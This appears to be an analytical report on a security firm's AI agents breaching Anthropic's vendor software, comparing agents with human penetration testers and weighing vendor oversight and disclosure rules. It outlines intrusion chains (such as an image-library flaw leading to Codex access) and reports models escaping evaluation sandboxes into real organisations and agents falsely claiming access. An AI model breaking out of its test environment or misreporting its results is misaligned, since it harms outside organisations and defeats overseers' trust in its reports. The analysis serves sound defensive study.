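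Vercel's customers can mark an environment variable as "sensitive", which prevents anyone from reading its value later. This control worked, as the variables that Vercel reported as compromised were unmarked, but it protected only the variables that customers had chosen to mark. Vercel has since strengthened the default settings, and it closed the incident on 16 October.

### How the risk adds up

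A single vendor may be quite safe while a company that uses many vendors is not. Imagine a company with 60 connected products, and suppose that attackers have a 1% chance of compromising each one in a given year. Each product then has a 99% chance of getting through the year safely. If the products fail independently, the chance that all 60 get through is 0.99 multiplied by itself 60 times, or about 55%. The chance of at least one compromise is the remainder:

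1 − 0.99^60 ≈ 45%

Most of those compromises might not matter much. If only 15 of the products can read sensitive data, the chance that attackers compromise at least one of them in a given year is 1 − 0.99^15, or about 14%. A company that had let all 60 read sensitive data could reduce its yearly risk from 45% to 14% by withdrawing that access from 45 of them, even if no vendor became more secure. The remaining risk still accumulates, reaching about 53% over five years.

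The 1% figure is invented, and real vendors differ. A vendor that holds tokens for hundreds of companies is a more attractive target than one that holds none. But the assumption of independence makes the calculation more misleading than the 1% figure does.

Products can be compromised together because their vendors rely on the same suppliers. Salesloft announced three new subprocessors for its services, including Drift, between February and May 2026. In an extreme case, all 15 sensitive products would depend on one supplier and be compromised only when it was, and the supplier would have the same 1% chance of being compromised in a year. The chance of any compromise would fall from 14% to 1%, but a compromise would affect all 15 products. The average number of compromised products per year is 0.15 in both cases. When products tend to be compromised together, a calculation that treats them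 as independent overstates the chance of at least one incident and understates the chance of many products being compromised at once.

One compromise can also lead to another. On 9 August 2025, three days before entering Cloudflare's Salesforce database, the attacker tried a token belonging to one of Cloudflare's customers. The token didn't work. Cloudflare doesn't know where it came from, but suggests the attacker may have found it in data stolen from an earlier Drift victim. If so, the attacker was already trying to use one company's data against another at the start of the thefts.

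The same can happen between products within one company. Some of the 45 supposedly harmless products may contain passwords or keys for the sensitive ones, just as Cloudflare's support cases contained tokens for its customers' accounts. If ten do, an attacker has 25 useful targets instead of 15, and the yearly chance of compromising at least one rises from 14% to about 22%.

Even 60 may be too low, because a company can only count the connections it knows about. *Security Update* states that Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, so a list of the products Vercel paid for would have left out the one the attacker used to get in.

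## What does "under 12 hours" show about the AI agents?

Cathedral's claim that its agents needed less than 12 hours is plausible, because other AI agents had done comparable things by October 2026. But the figure doesn't show that the agents were faster than skilled people or that they worked without much help. Showing either would require knowing exactly what Cathedral timed and what its staff did, and those details aren't public.

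### What the clock measured

The 12 hours probably ended when the agents found paths, but the subheading of Yildirim's article gives the figure as the time they took "to hack into Anthropic". *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* (Fadilpašić, 2026) also treats the figure as the time to a completed hack.

The starting point is just as unclear. Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026) gives the time from when the agents started running to when they gained access. 凤凰网 also starts from when they began running, but stops when they found a path. Neither makes clear whether agents were also running during the several days of failed attempts on Anthropic's own software.

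If those attempts lasted three days, or 72 hours, adding the 12 hours makes 84, seven times the published figure. If people worked on the attempts for eight hours on each of those days, the attempts took 24 hours of work and the total is 36.

The result also depends on whether pauses are counted and which end point is used. Suppose that after the same three days, the agents start on a vendor's product and find a path 16 hours later. The staff pause them for five of those hours to check their results. The agents open the first file two hours after finding the path.

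| When the clock starts | Hours to the first path | Hours to the first data opened |
|---|---|---|
| First scan of Anthropic's own software | 88 | 90 |
| First attempt on a vendor's product | 16 | 18 |
| First attempt on a vendor's product, leaving out the pauses | 11 | 13 |

Only one of the six figures is under 12 hours, though all of them describe the same invented test.

Which period to measure depends on the question. Anthropic's security staff would want to know how long they had to notice and respond between the first attempt on a vendor's product and the time the agents opened data. Someone planning an attack would want to know how long the whole effort took. The anonymous official in 凤凰网's account was shocked at how little time the agents needed, which makes most sense if the 12 hours covered the whole effort.

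Whether the earlier days should count depends on what Cathedral learned from them. Probing a company's own systems often reveals its sign-in pages, employees' names and signs of which outside products it uses. If Cathedral used such information, the failed attempts helped prepare for the successful one. If it didn't, another attacker could skip them and go straight to the vendors, and 12 hours would be a fairer estimate of the work involved.

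It would also help to know who made the direct attempts. If the agents made them, their record at Anthropic includes several days of failure. If people made them, the agents may have succeeded later because they were more capable than those people, or because Cathedral had switched to vendors' software that was weaker than Anthropic's.

### The OpenAI test

In September 2026, the security firm Hacktron published a similar figure for a test of OpenAI, with much more detail. Three researchers in India carried out the test, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. They used Claude and reported their findings through OpenAI's bug bounty programme on 25 July.

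The researchers entered OpenAI's systems through another organisation's software, as happened at Anthropic. OpenAI's community forum runs on Discourse. Bradbury (2026), in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*, explains that uploading a specially made image could trigger a flaw in libheif, the library that decodes images for the forum, and give an attacker control of the forum's server. A flaw in OpenAI's own single sign-on then let the researchers into forum users' accounts for ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One employee had connected Codex to OpenAI's internal code. To prove they had access, the researchers instructed Codex to propose a harmless change to that code. They avoided viewing sensitive information.

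CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* quotes Hacktron as saying that it took less than 72 hours to get from "initial discovery" to OpenAI's code. But Bradbury reports that the researchers had begun looking for flaws at leading AI companies a few months earlier, so the 72 hours cover only the time after they had found something promising. Cathedral may also have started counting only after it had picked out a product that looked weak.

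The choice of model also affected the time. Claude Opus 4.8 helped the researchers discover the libheif flaw, but they couldn't build a reliable attack with that model. Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July, and the researchers used it to build a working attack overnight. 李, in *用魔法打败魔法，OpenAI被Claude“黑了*, adds that Opus 5 first wrote a version for one type of processor within hours, then adapted it to the type that Discourse's servers use. The researchers reported their access on the 25th, so the 72 hours can't have started before the 22nd, and as much as two days may have passed before Opus 5 was available. If Anthropic had released it a month later, the same three people with the same flaw would probably have reported a much longer time.

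Three specialists chose the target, guided the model and recognised what they could do with a forum server. The case therefore doesn't show that anyone could now hack a company like OpenAI with tools costing $200 a month, though the price may be right. *Дослідники використали Claude з Anthropic для злому OpenAI* (Сизов, 2026) relays that claim from Matt Fredrikson, chief executive of the AI security company Gray Swan. Schneier, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, makes the point more carefully about another Anthropic model, Mythos, warning that in specialised fields it "may succeed for whoever brings the expertise".

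Outsiders can check part of Hacktron's account. Discourse confirmed the flaw and published a security notice on 28 July, and OpenAI paid a $6,500 bounty for the flaw on its side. No vendor has done the same for the flaws that Cathedral used, so outsiders can't judge how hard its agents' task was.

### Agents against professional testers

A fair comparison would give people and agents the same target, the same starting information and the same amount of time. It would include several people and several agents, because testers differ a lot, and it would count failures as well as successes. As far as anyone outside Cathedral knows, its test had no human group.

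AI agents had already competed against people in hacking contests. Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025) reports that in one contest, five of eight AI teams solved 19 of the 20 challenges, while 12% of human teams solved all 20. But contest organisers plant flaws they know can be found, while a tester of real software doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

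In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared the two groups on a large university's live computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. They paid ten professionals $2,000 each and asked them to work for at least ten hours. They also tested several AI systems, including their own, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model gives tasks to other agents, and a separate component checks their findings before submitting them. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers scored only the first ten. They awarded points for each flaw's technical difficulty and added between 1 and 8 points for its severity.

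| Tester | Valid findings | Severity points | Difficulty points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 9 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 4 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |

ARTEMIS with a mix of models came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It would also have come second on severity alone, behind a different person. Two professionals submitted more valid findings than it did. Lin and colleagues caution that they had too few participants for meaningful statistical tests.

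All ten professionals found at least one critical flaw that gave them control of a system or administrator access. They had up to ten hours of active work over as many as four days. Skilled people can therefore get serious access in under 12 hours, at least on that network.

Anthropic's vendors may have been harder targets than the university, which gave every participant an account with a student's permissions. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked. But Lin and colleagues used models from 2025, while Cathedral could choose from much better ones. The study can't show how long ten professionals would have needed to break into the products Cathedral attacked.

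In the study, Codex marked its work as finished in under 20 minutes but outscored only two of the professionals, so stopping early was not a sign of skill.

Agents and people also missed different things. ARTEMIS broke into an old server that the professionals couldn't, because their browsers refused to open its page. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a remote-control tool with a graphical interface, but ARTEMIS, which worked through text commands, missed it. Sales and HR products usually run in a browser, so this weakness would have mattered at Anthropic if Cathedral's agents shared it. They may not have, since models had become better at using graphical interfaces by 2026.

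Other evidence from 2026 is on a much larger scale but has no human group for comparison. Runtime's *Anthropic teases the potential of Mythos Preview* reports that companies working with Anthropic used the model to find more than ten thousand serious flaws in a month. KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* describes a test that Anthropic ran with US intelligence agencies. These results make it more plausible that Cathedral's agents could find flaws quickly. But the companies were examining their own software and the agencies were helping with the test, so neither result shows how long an outsider would need. Finding a flaw also doesn't by itself give an attacker access to anyone's data.

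### What the agents did and what people did

Nobody has publicly said which models Cathedral used, how many agents it ran, what they cost or what information they had at the start. Nobody has publicly said how often the agents failed either, or how much the staff corrected them and made choices for them.

Hacktron found that one model release can make the difference between failure and success, but the software around the model matters too. Using GPT-5, ARTEMIS outscored five of the ten professionals, while a simpler system called CyAgent came last with the same model. Many other people could do what Cathedral did if it combined a public model with simple software. The result would be harder to copy if it relied on Cathedral's own system, because it would depend more on the company's engineering.

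The number of agents determines how much work fits into 12 hours. In that time, 200 agents do 2,400 hours of work, which would take one person more than a year of 40-hour weeks. Running hundreds of agents at once is an advantage of AI, since few companies could hire 200 testers for a day, but it is a different advantage from being quick or clever at a single task. Defenders might also notice 200 agents more easily than one.

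The cost of running an agent affects who could afford to repeat the test. ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour with GPT-5, far less than the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. But the version that beat nine professionals cost $59 an hour, so the study did not find an agent that performed that well for about $18 an hour.

Prior knowledge can save a lot of time. The highest-scoring professional had studied the university's systems at length before the official start, and Lin and colleagues think this sped up their progress. They also gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed. It then found each at least once, though one, in a login page, only with the most detailed hint. If Cathedral's staff told the agents which product to examine, or what kind of flaw to look for, the agents had a much easier job than if they started with only Anthropic's name.

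Failures matter because a security company can choose which results to publicise. Suppose its agents have a 10% chance of getting into any one company within 12 hours. If it tries 20 companies, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, and it can announce only that success. There is no sign that Cathedral did this, but the 12-hour figure would look the same if it had. Real failure rates can be high. Yildirim mentions a hacker who used agents powered by DeepSeek and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against more than 1,200 websites over several weeks. The hacker reportedly broke into more than 100 of them, roughly one in 12.

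Agents also report successes that never happened. ARTEMIS claimed to have logged in with default passwords because the server returned "200 OK", when it had only been redirected to the login page. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral got in, so the main result was real. But Cathedral's staff may have spent hours rejecting false reports, and the 12 hours may not include that time.

The human contribution is the hardest of these to measure. Chowdhary calls Cathedral's agents "autonomous" but doesn't say how much the staff directed them. Anthropic gave more detail in November 2025 about a campaign it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations that September and succeeded in a few cases. Runtime's *The AI-powered hacks are here* quotes Anthropic's estimate that AI performed 80–90% of the campaign, with people stepping in at perhaps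 four to six critical points. Anthropic's Jacob Klein said people had to review the work because Claude exaggerated its access.

A share like this can understate the human contribution if every step counts equally. An agent may send thousands of requests while a person makes one decision that determines whether any of them can succeed. In Cathedral's test, turning from Anthropic's own software to its vendors' was probably such a decision. If a person made it, the agents could have done 99% of the steps without having the most important idea.

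Agents can also break into real companies without a person directing them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI startup Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman writes in *The Defender's Window* that the agents acted autonomously and combined several weaknesses, including previously unknown flaws. This incident is the best evidence that Cathedral's agents could have worked largely alone, though it doesn't show that they did.

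Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own evaluation runs. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, describes the first three incidents Anthropic disclosed, in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. Unlike in Cathedral's test, Anthropic's models were the intruders, and nobody had meant them to attack a real organisation. Anthropic had given them a fictional scenario in which they had to retrieve a secret from another machine, in test environments that should have had no internet access.

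Three incidents in 141,000 runs does not give a success rate, because most of the models presumably could never reach a real organisation. The models that got in used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Cathedral's agents probably had a harder task, since the vendors had to fix their software before Anthropic would turn it back on.

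## Which security weaknesses were identified, and how serious were they?

The weaknesses were serious enough to let outsiders into parts of Anthropic's sales, HR and IT systems, but it is much less clear that they put the company's AI models at risk. Commentators disagreed about what was at fault. Cathedral pointed to ordinary business software and to defences that lag behind attackers, while Alex Stamos, who reviewed its draft report, faulted Anthropic's oversight of its vendors. 凤凰网 also cites a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, as a critic of the company's reliance on commercial software, but he made a different argument in the posts announcing his resignation.

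Nobody has published severity scores for the flaws that Cathedral used. Security teams often rate flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The basic score depends on how easily an attacker can use the flaw, for instance whether they must sign in first, and on whether it lets them read data, change it or take the product offline. Such scores would be a poor measure of the harm to Anthropic, because they don't account for what a particular customer keeps in the product. For example, a flaw rated 9 in a tool for ordering lunch may matter less than one rated 6 in a tool connected to the payroll.

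The public accounts describe the agents only reading data, so it is unclear whether they could also have changed anything. Write access would matter because an intruder who can send Slack messages can pose as a colleague and ask for a password, and one who can edit HR records might redirect someone's salary. A criminal would have a reason to do either, although Cathedral did not.

### Ordinary software and slow defences

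Cathedral writes in its draft that weaknesses in ordinary enterprise software can compromise even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic's confirmation is enough to show that this can happen, but security specialists already knew it could, since the theft of Drift tokens in 2025 had exposed data at Cloudflare and several cybersecurity companies. Cathedral added a case in which AI agents found the way in, at a company that builds some of the world's most capable AI models.

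The draft's wording is also broader than the confirmed facts. In the passage Yildirim quotes, Cathedral refers to compromising an organisation's "infrastructure". Sales and HR systems are infrastructure in a loose sense, but a reader may picture the computers on which Anthropic trains and runs Claude. Neither company has said the agents got into those computers.

According to 凤凰网, Cathedral's draft also describes a serious gap between new methods of attack and the defences around America's most vulnerable technology. One intrusion can't establish such a trend, because it mostly shows what the attacker could do. The evidence about the defence in this case is mixed. Anthropic says its own software withstood several days of attempts and its monitoring detected some of Cathedral's activity. The vendors also worked fairly quickly. If Cathedral notified them in October, as it did Anthropic, they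 fixed the flaws within 25 days, whereas ServiceNow took more than six weeks after first receiving a report of a similar problem.

Figures from elsewhere support Cathedral better. Anthropic has reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and could confirm fixes for 629, or about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*. The true share may be higher, because maintainers don't always announce a repair. Volunteers also run many of these projects, while the makers of business software have paid staff. Even so, a backlog of more than 4,000 flaws suggests that AI can find flaws much faster than people repair them. Starting in January 2027, Anthropic plans to give maintainers 30 days to fix serious flaws before technical details become public, which is less time than it allows now.

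Before he read Cathedral's draft, Stamos had already argued that defenders were in trouble for an economic reason. *‘Patch Tuesday will lead to Ransom Wednesday’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises an article Stamos published in late September. He expects attackers to run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on cheap hardware at almost no cost. Defenders have to pay retail prices for the best models while also repairing decades of old code, which a school district or a small bank can't afford. Patch Tuesday is Microsoft's monthly release of security fixes. Attackers can study a fix to work out which flaw it repairs, and Stamos expects ransomware groups to automate every step of their attacks.

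Anthropic has far more resources for defence than a poor school district. It makes some of the best models for finding flaws and can use them on its own code. But part of its security depends on vendors that may not have the same money or access. Tom's Hardware made a similar point in April, that Mythos, Anthropic's model for security work, can do little about bugs in a supplier's tools unless someone has used it to examine them. Such a gap would explain why Cathedral failed against Anthropic's own software but succeeded against software Anthropic had bought. A general lag in defence would not explain the difference, because it should have weakened both.

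### Anthropic's oversight of its vendors

Stamos considered the problems significant and told the Post that they showed shortcomings in how Anthropic managed its vendors, though he admitted that this is hard for every company. The criticism was Stamos's alone and was aimed at Anthropic, but Tangermann attributes it to "experts" and applies it to AI developers in general.

The accounts don't give his reasons. A company can oversee a vendor in several ways, but not all of them would have helped here. Before buying a product, it can ask for independent security test results. This probably wouldn't have prevented the intrusion, because such tests often miss flaws and customers can rarely inspect a vendor's code. Once the product is running, the company can limit which data the product can read by restricting its tokens and scopes, and can watch for unusual requests.

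Stamos's criticism is most convincing if the products could reach more data than they needed. If a flaw in a single sales tool exposed salary records and Slack messages as well as sales contacts, Anthropic had given that tool access to data it had no use for. If each kind of data instead came from a flaw in the product meant to hold it, such as salaries from an HR product, Anthropic could have done little except choose another vendor or notice the intrusion sooner. Stamos had read the draft when he said that Anthropic could have done better, which makes overly broad access somewhat more likely, but he may have meant the monitoring or the choice of vendors.

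With the vendors' permission, Anthropic could also have used its own models to test their products before Cathedral's agents reached them, much as its partners had used Mythos on their own software. Most customers don't have this option. Neither Anthropic nor the vendors have said whether anyone did such testing.

Stamos has commercial interests in the matter. He announced his move to Cognition less than four weeks before the Post published his comments. According to Constantin, his job there includes helping to launch new security products, and one idea is a tool that rewrites old enterprise software in a modern form. A story about weak enterprise software helps to sell such a tool. But Cognition also uses Anthropic's models in its products, which gives him a reason to avoid offending Anthropic. His comments don't clearly serve either interest. Blaming the software rather than the customer's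 management would have promoted Cognition's tool better.

He also tends not to panic about AI. In the September article he wrote that the problems "can be fixed" and that it was time to "get to work instead of freaking out". His calling a finding significant therefore counts for more than it would from someone who says so about every finding. However, his comments on vendors don't support Cathedral's claims about national security, which he does not address in the public accounts.

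### What Coxon wrote about Slack

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, about seven weeks before the Cathedral story. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, says his posts on X reached more than 100 million people overnight.

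In his thread, Coxon calls the race to build superintelligence "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". Slack stands here for the company's internal conversations. He objects to a few employees of a private business making a decision that could affect everybody, and he would presumably object just as much if they used a perfectly secure messaging service. 凤凰网 reports that he criticised Anthropic's reliance on commercial software, but this passage doesn't show that an insider warned about this kind of weakness before Cathedral found it.

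Nothing else in the seven posts concerns office software or the security of Anthropic's data. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) also takes Coxon to mean that private companies should not make this decision alone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct, but he was agreeing about the danger that AI could kill everyone. Coxon may have criticised commercial software elsewhere, and the Post may have drawn on that. Judging by the thread, however, he did not predict Cathedral's findings.

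His posts contain one relevant prediction, that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything". It concerns the power of attackers, and is closer to Cathedral's diagnosis than to a complaint about Slack.

The criticism that 凤凰网 attributes to him still deserves an answer, because others may share it. A leading AI company could write its own messaging and HR tools, or run bought software on its own servers. It would then depend less on vendors' security, and an attacker couldn't reach it by breaking into a product that hundreds of companies share. But in-house tools have flaws too, and fewer people look for them. A company that hosts its own software may also install fixes late, as Scalingo did with Metabase. Writing a payroll system would also take engineers away from other work, including security.

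A cheaper measure is to keep only the most sensitive research out of general-purpose tools. Anthropic may already do this, in which case the Slack messages about advanced models that Cathedral says it reached may have been fairly harmless.

### Anthropic's detection and repairs

Anthropic answered with a series of factual statements, most of which are probably true, though each of them proves less than it seems to.

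It said first that Cathedral had spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. This suggests that the software is reasonably strong, but how strong depends on how hard Cathedral tried. One researcher working for three afternoons is a much weaker test than a hundred agents running day and night. Real attackers also switch to an easier target when they get stuck, as Cathedral did. The statement therefore has limited value as a defence of Anthropic. It even supports Stamos, because if the company's own software was hard to break, the vendors' products were the weak point and needed the closest watching.

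Anthropic also said that its monitoring flagged "some" of Cathedral's activity before the report arrived, but didn't say which activity. The direct attempts on Anthropic's software lasted for days and would have produced many failed requests, so they were probably easier to notice than a valid-looking request from an approved sales tool. If the monitoring caught only those attempts, it missed the route that succeeded and detected attacks only where Anthropic was already strong. Detecting the agents inside the HR or IT systems would have mattered more. Anthropic's statement that it "shut off their access" is slight evidence that it did detect them there, because failed attempts would have left no access to shut off. But Anthropic may have cut off access only after receiving Cathedral's report.

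Even on the more favorable reading, an intruder can do a lot in a day. An agent that opens one document every ten seconds can open 360 in an hour and 2,880 in eight hours. Ending an intrusion on the day of the alert is fast compared with the Drift thefts, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who knew what to look for, as the three-minute export from Cloudflare shows.

Cutting off Cathedral also didn't necessarily fix the flaws it had used. If Anthropic only blocked the accounts or internet addresses Cathedral was using, another attacker could still have exploited the same flaws. Switching off the products removed that risk for Anthropic. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic kept them off until the vendors confirmed the fixes, but not whether it switched them off the day it cut off Cathedral or some days later. Any delay would have left the flaws exploitable in the meantime.

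Waiting for the fixes was a sound decision, though probably an inconvenient one for staff, who had to manage without the tools. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone tested the fixes or it took the vendors' word for them. Cathedral could have rerun its agents against the repaired products, perhaps within hours. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it restored the products with the same permissions. A fix removes one flaw, but if the tool can still read the same data, the next flaw will expose it. Anthropic says it closed the exposed access paths, which could mean that it reduced the permissions or only that the vendors repaired the flaws.

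Anthropic says it has no evidence that anyone else exploited the flaws, but it has not said how long the flaws existed or what period it checked. A flaw can exist in a product for years before a researcher finds it, while companies often keep detailed logs for only a few months, so earlier exploitation could have gone undetected.

Anthropic also told federal officials about the incident, but did not make public which officials or when. The briefing is weak evidence of how serious Anthropic thought the incident was, because a company that had already clashed with the Pentagon would have wanted officials to hear its side regardless, especially if Cathedral's report was going around the government.

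Anthropic has apparently not published a full account. Its *Security* page, where it collects its posts on the subject, listed nothing between 8 October and 2 December. At the end of November, EconoTimes reported that the company had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and had introduced restricted computing clusters for sensitive models. The article doesn't mention Cathedral, and work on that scale probably began before October, so it may not have been a response to Cathedral.

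The figure of 18,000 is also a poor guide to this kind of weakness. EconoTimes doesn't say how severe the issues were or how long the work took, and an "issue" can be anything from an outdated software library to a flaw that lets intruders in. A flaw on a vendor's servers might not count as internal, in which case Anthropic could fix all 18,000 and still be exposed to an intrusion like Cathedral's. The restricted clusters are more relevant, because they could stop an intruder who is already in the office systems from reaching the models.

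### The national-security argument

Cathedral and the anonymous Trump administration official both consider the findings a matter of national security. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated that side of them. Neither position is set out in detail, but the argument for concern seems to go as follows:

1. Outsiders reached internal data at Anthropic.
2. A foreign state could do the same.
3. The data is valuable to that state, either in itself or because it helps the state to reach the AI models.
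4. Weaknesses in Anthropic's business software therefore endanger national security.

Anthropic has confirmed that outsiders got in, so its charge of exaggeration must be about a later part of the argument.

A foreign state could probably do something similar. Cathedral was stronger than the official's remark about "a bunch of kids" suggests, since it was well funded and one of its founders had held a senior post at the Pentagon. Even so, large intelligence services have far more staff and experience than a company a few months old, and by Anthropic's account a Chinese state-sponsored group was already using Claude Code for attacks in 2025. A state also isn't bound by the rules of a bounty programme, so it can bribe an employee or keep whatever it finds.

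Spying is harder than testing in one way, because a spy usually wants to stay for months, while Cathedral needed to get in only once and then reported itself. Monitoring that notices "some" activity has many more chances to catch someone over months than over a day. A careful spy would respond by working slowly, which can succeed, as the Drift thefts followed months of access to Salesloft's systems. But a state would have to find other flaws, because the ones Cathedral used are no longer available.

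The value of the data is harder to judge. Yildirim reports that officials fear Chinese hackers could use Anthropic's trade secrets to copy its models and perhaps surpass them. Slack messages and meeting transcripts could contain such secrets. For example, a rival who reads that an expensive training method failed can avoid trying it. Cathedral says that some of the messages were about advanced AI models, but that description would also cover a sales team's discussion of a model's launch date. Anyone who wanted to use real research secrets would still need the chips and engineers to build a model.

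Salary and job-offer data could help a foreign intelligence service recruit an insider, since it would like to know who works on what, how much they earn and who has just been refused a raise. Business contacts could help it impersonate a partner. The case at OpenAI shows why officials worry about insiders, because the alleged plan did not require a software flaw. According to Yildirim, the engineer accused of planting a recording device is a Saudi national who was allegedly in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, and the FBI is exploring whether the engineer meant to offer information to the Saudi government.

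Much of this would be espionage against a company, and the harm might stop there. But 凤凰网 reports that the official was shocked that anyone could so quickly get into the sensitive systems of a company that holds something close to nuclear-weapons material. This comparison makes sense for the model weights, if one accepts that the models are that dangerous, but Cathedral got into the office systems. Reading a uranium plant's payroll is a security breach, and how serious it is depends on whether the payroll helps the intruder get uranium.

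An intruder in Anthropic's business systems would have to do several more things to steal a model. They would need to find something useful there, such as a password in a message or the name of an employee who works with the weights. They would then have to get through whatever separate defences protect the weights and copy a very large amount of data without setting off an alarm. Suppose the intruder has a one-in-two chance of getting into the business systems and a one-in-two chance of finding something useful once inside. If the remaining defences also fail half the time, the whole attempt succeeds with this probability:

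0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or one in eight

If they fail only one time in 50, the probability is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.005, or one in 200. These figures are invented, but they show that the danger to the models depends heavily on defences that Cathedral apparently never tested. As far as the public accounts show, its agents neither reached the weights nor tried to, so Anthropic is right that the test doesn't show the models were in danger. The official could reply that even one in 200 is too high for something so dangerous.

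### How outsiders reached Mythos in April

An incident from April 2026 offers some evidence on whether ordinary business details can help someone reach a model. Early that month, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. The partners included Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and more than 40 other organisations also took part. Anthropic considered the model too good at finding flaws for a general release.

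A small group of outsiders on the chat service Discord got access anyway. They reportedly combined a contractor's access to one of Anthropic's vendors with details of how Anthropic named its models. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, links the access to knowledge from an earlier data breach, reportedly at Mercor, a startup that supplies contractors to train AI models. An expert quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) said it had taken only "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess".

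Someone seems to have guessed Mythos's web address from the pattern in the addresses of Anthropic's older models. Knowing the address shouldn't have been enough to get in, because the server should check whether a user is allowed to use that particular model. The guess apparently worked because the contractor's account was valid and nothing stopped it from opening Mythos as well. According to Tom's Hardware, the breach may have exposed several of Anthropic's other models too, which would make sense if their addresses followed the same pattern.

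The group seems to have done little harm. newsanarchist (2026), an anonymous site and a weak source, reports that the group used the model for tasks like building simple websites. The site also quotes Anthropic as saying that it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond the vendor's environment or affected Anthropic's own systems.

| | Mythos, April 2026 | Cathedral, October 2026 |
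|---|---|---|
| Who got in | Members of a Discord group | A security company's AI agents |
| Way in | A contractor's account and a guessed address | Flaws in vendors' business software |
| What they reached | The use of an unreleased model | Sales, HR and IT systems |
| What Anthropic said stayed safe | Its own systems | Model weights, source code and users' conversations |

In both cases outsiders avoided Anthropic's own defences by coming in through another company. The Discord group's case also shows that an intruder doesn't need information that looks secret. A naming pattern, which a company might not consider sensitive, became useful when someone combined it with a valid account. Cathedral's agents reached some "basic user account records" and, according to Cathedral, internal messages, and either could contain similar details. Anthropic's description of the access as "limited" is therefore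 less reassuring than it sounds, because the harm a detail can do depends on what the intruder already has.

The April case only partly supports the official's fears. The outsiders could send requests to Mythos and read its answers, but they didn't get the weights, and Anthropic could end their access by closing an account or changing an address. Until then, a hostile state with the same access could have used the model to search for flaws or trained its own model on the answers, and either would have been serious. But a state that copied the weights could run the model on its own computers, and Anthropic couldn't switch it off.

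## Did the test stay within the rules, and who could authorise it?

The public evidence doesn't settle whether Cathedral broke Anthropic's rules. Anthropic invites researchers to attack its own software, so it had probably permitted the direct attempts that failed. It is much less certain that it had permitted the part that succeeded, because the agents went through other companies' products, which Anthropic may have had no right to offer for testing.

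### The accusation and the reply

Reports of the accusation differ slightly. According to Yildirim, Anthropic said Cathedral broke the programme's rules by failing to disclose the full extent of its activity. Chowdhary writes that Cathedral did not disclose all of its testing, which could include the failed attempts on Anthropic's own software. 凤凰网 seems to report two complaints, that Cathedral didn't fully follow the rules and that it didn't truthfully disclose everything it did inside Anthropic's systems. If these are separate, there may be another alleged breach that nobody has described.

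Cathedral's statement that it kept data access to the "absolute minimum" doesn't answer the accusation, since a tester can open very little data and still leave some of it out of the report. The statement probably comes from the draft report, because Cathedral's spokesperson declined to comment, and Cathedral may have written that draft before it knew of the accusation.

Neither company has published a log of the agents' activity, Cathedral's report to Anthropic or the rule Anthropic has in mind. Anthropic presumably noticed the omission by comparing Cathedral's report with its own logs. If so, it knows of specific actions that Cathedral left out and could probably describe them without identifying a vendor. The omission could be innocent, because agents can take thousands of steps and the staff writing the report have to summarise them.

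### Which programme applied

Yildirim and 凤凰网 describe a bug bounty programme, while Chowdhary names a vulnerability disclosure programme. The bounty is more likely, because Anthropic closed its disclosure programme to new reports on 7 May 2026, about five months before Cathedral's report, and sent researchers to the bounty instead. The confusion is understandable, because Anthropic still listed a "Responsible Disclosure Policy" alongside its bounty programmes in July.

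The difference matters because the closed programme excluded any system run by a service provider, even one at an Anthropic web address, and told researchers to follow the provider's own rules. The bounty rules that Anthropic posted on the same day contain no such exclusion. They mention "core" and "in-scope" assets but don't list them, so Cathedral's permission to test a vendor's product may depend on a separate list. The lack of an exclusion doesn't itself give permission, because the rules refer to testing "Anthropic's systems", and it is debatable whether that includes an Anthropic account on a vendor's server.

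Under the bounty rules, Anthropic may pay $100 for a flaw of this kind, where a third party makes the fix and Anthropic coordinates it. The company evidently wants to hear about such flaws, but accepting a report doesn't authorise the test that produced it.

In the retellings, Anthropic objects to what Cathedral disclosed but not to its choice of target. If the vendors' products had clearly been off limits, Anthropic could have made a simpler and more damaging accusation. The absence of that accusation from the retellings is weak evidence that the products weren't clearly off limits, because the retellings quote so little of Anthropic's statement.

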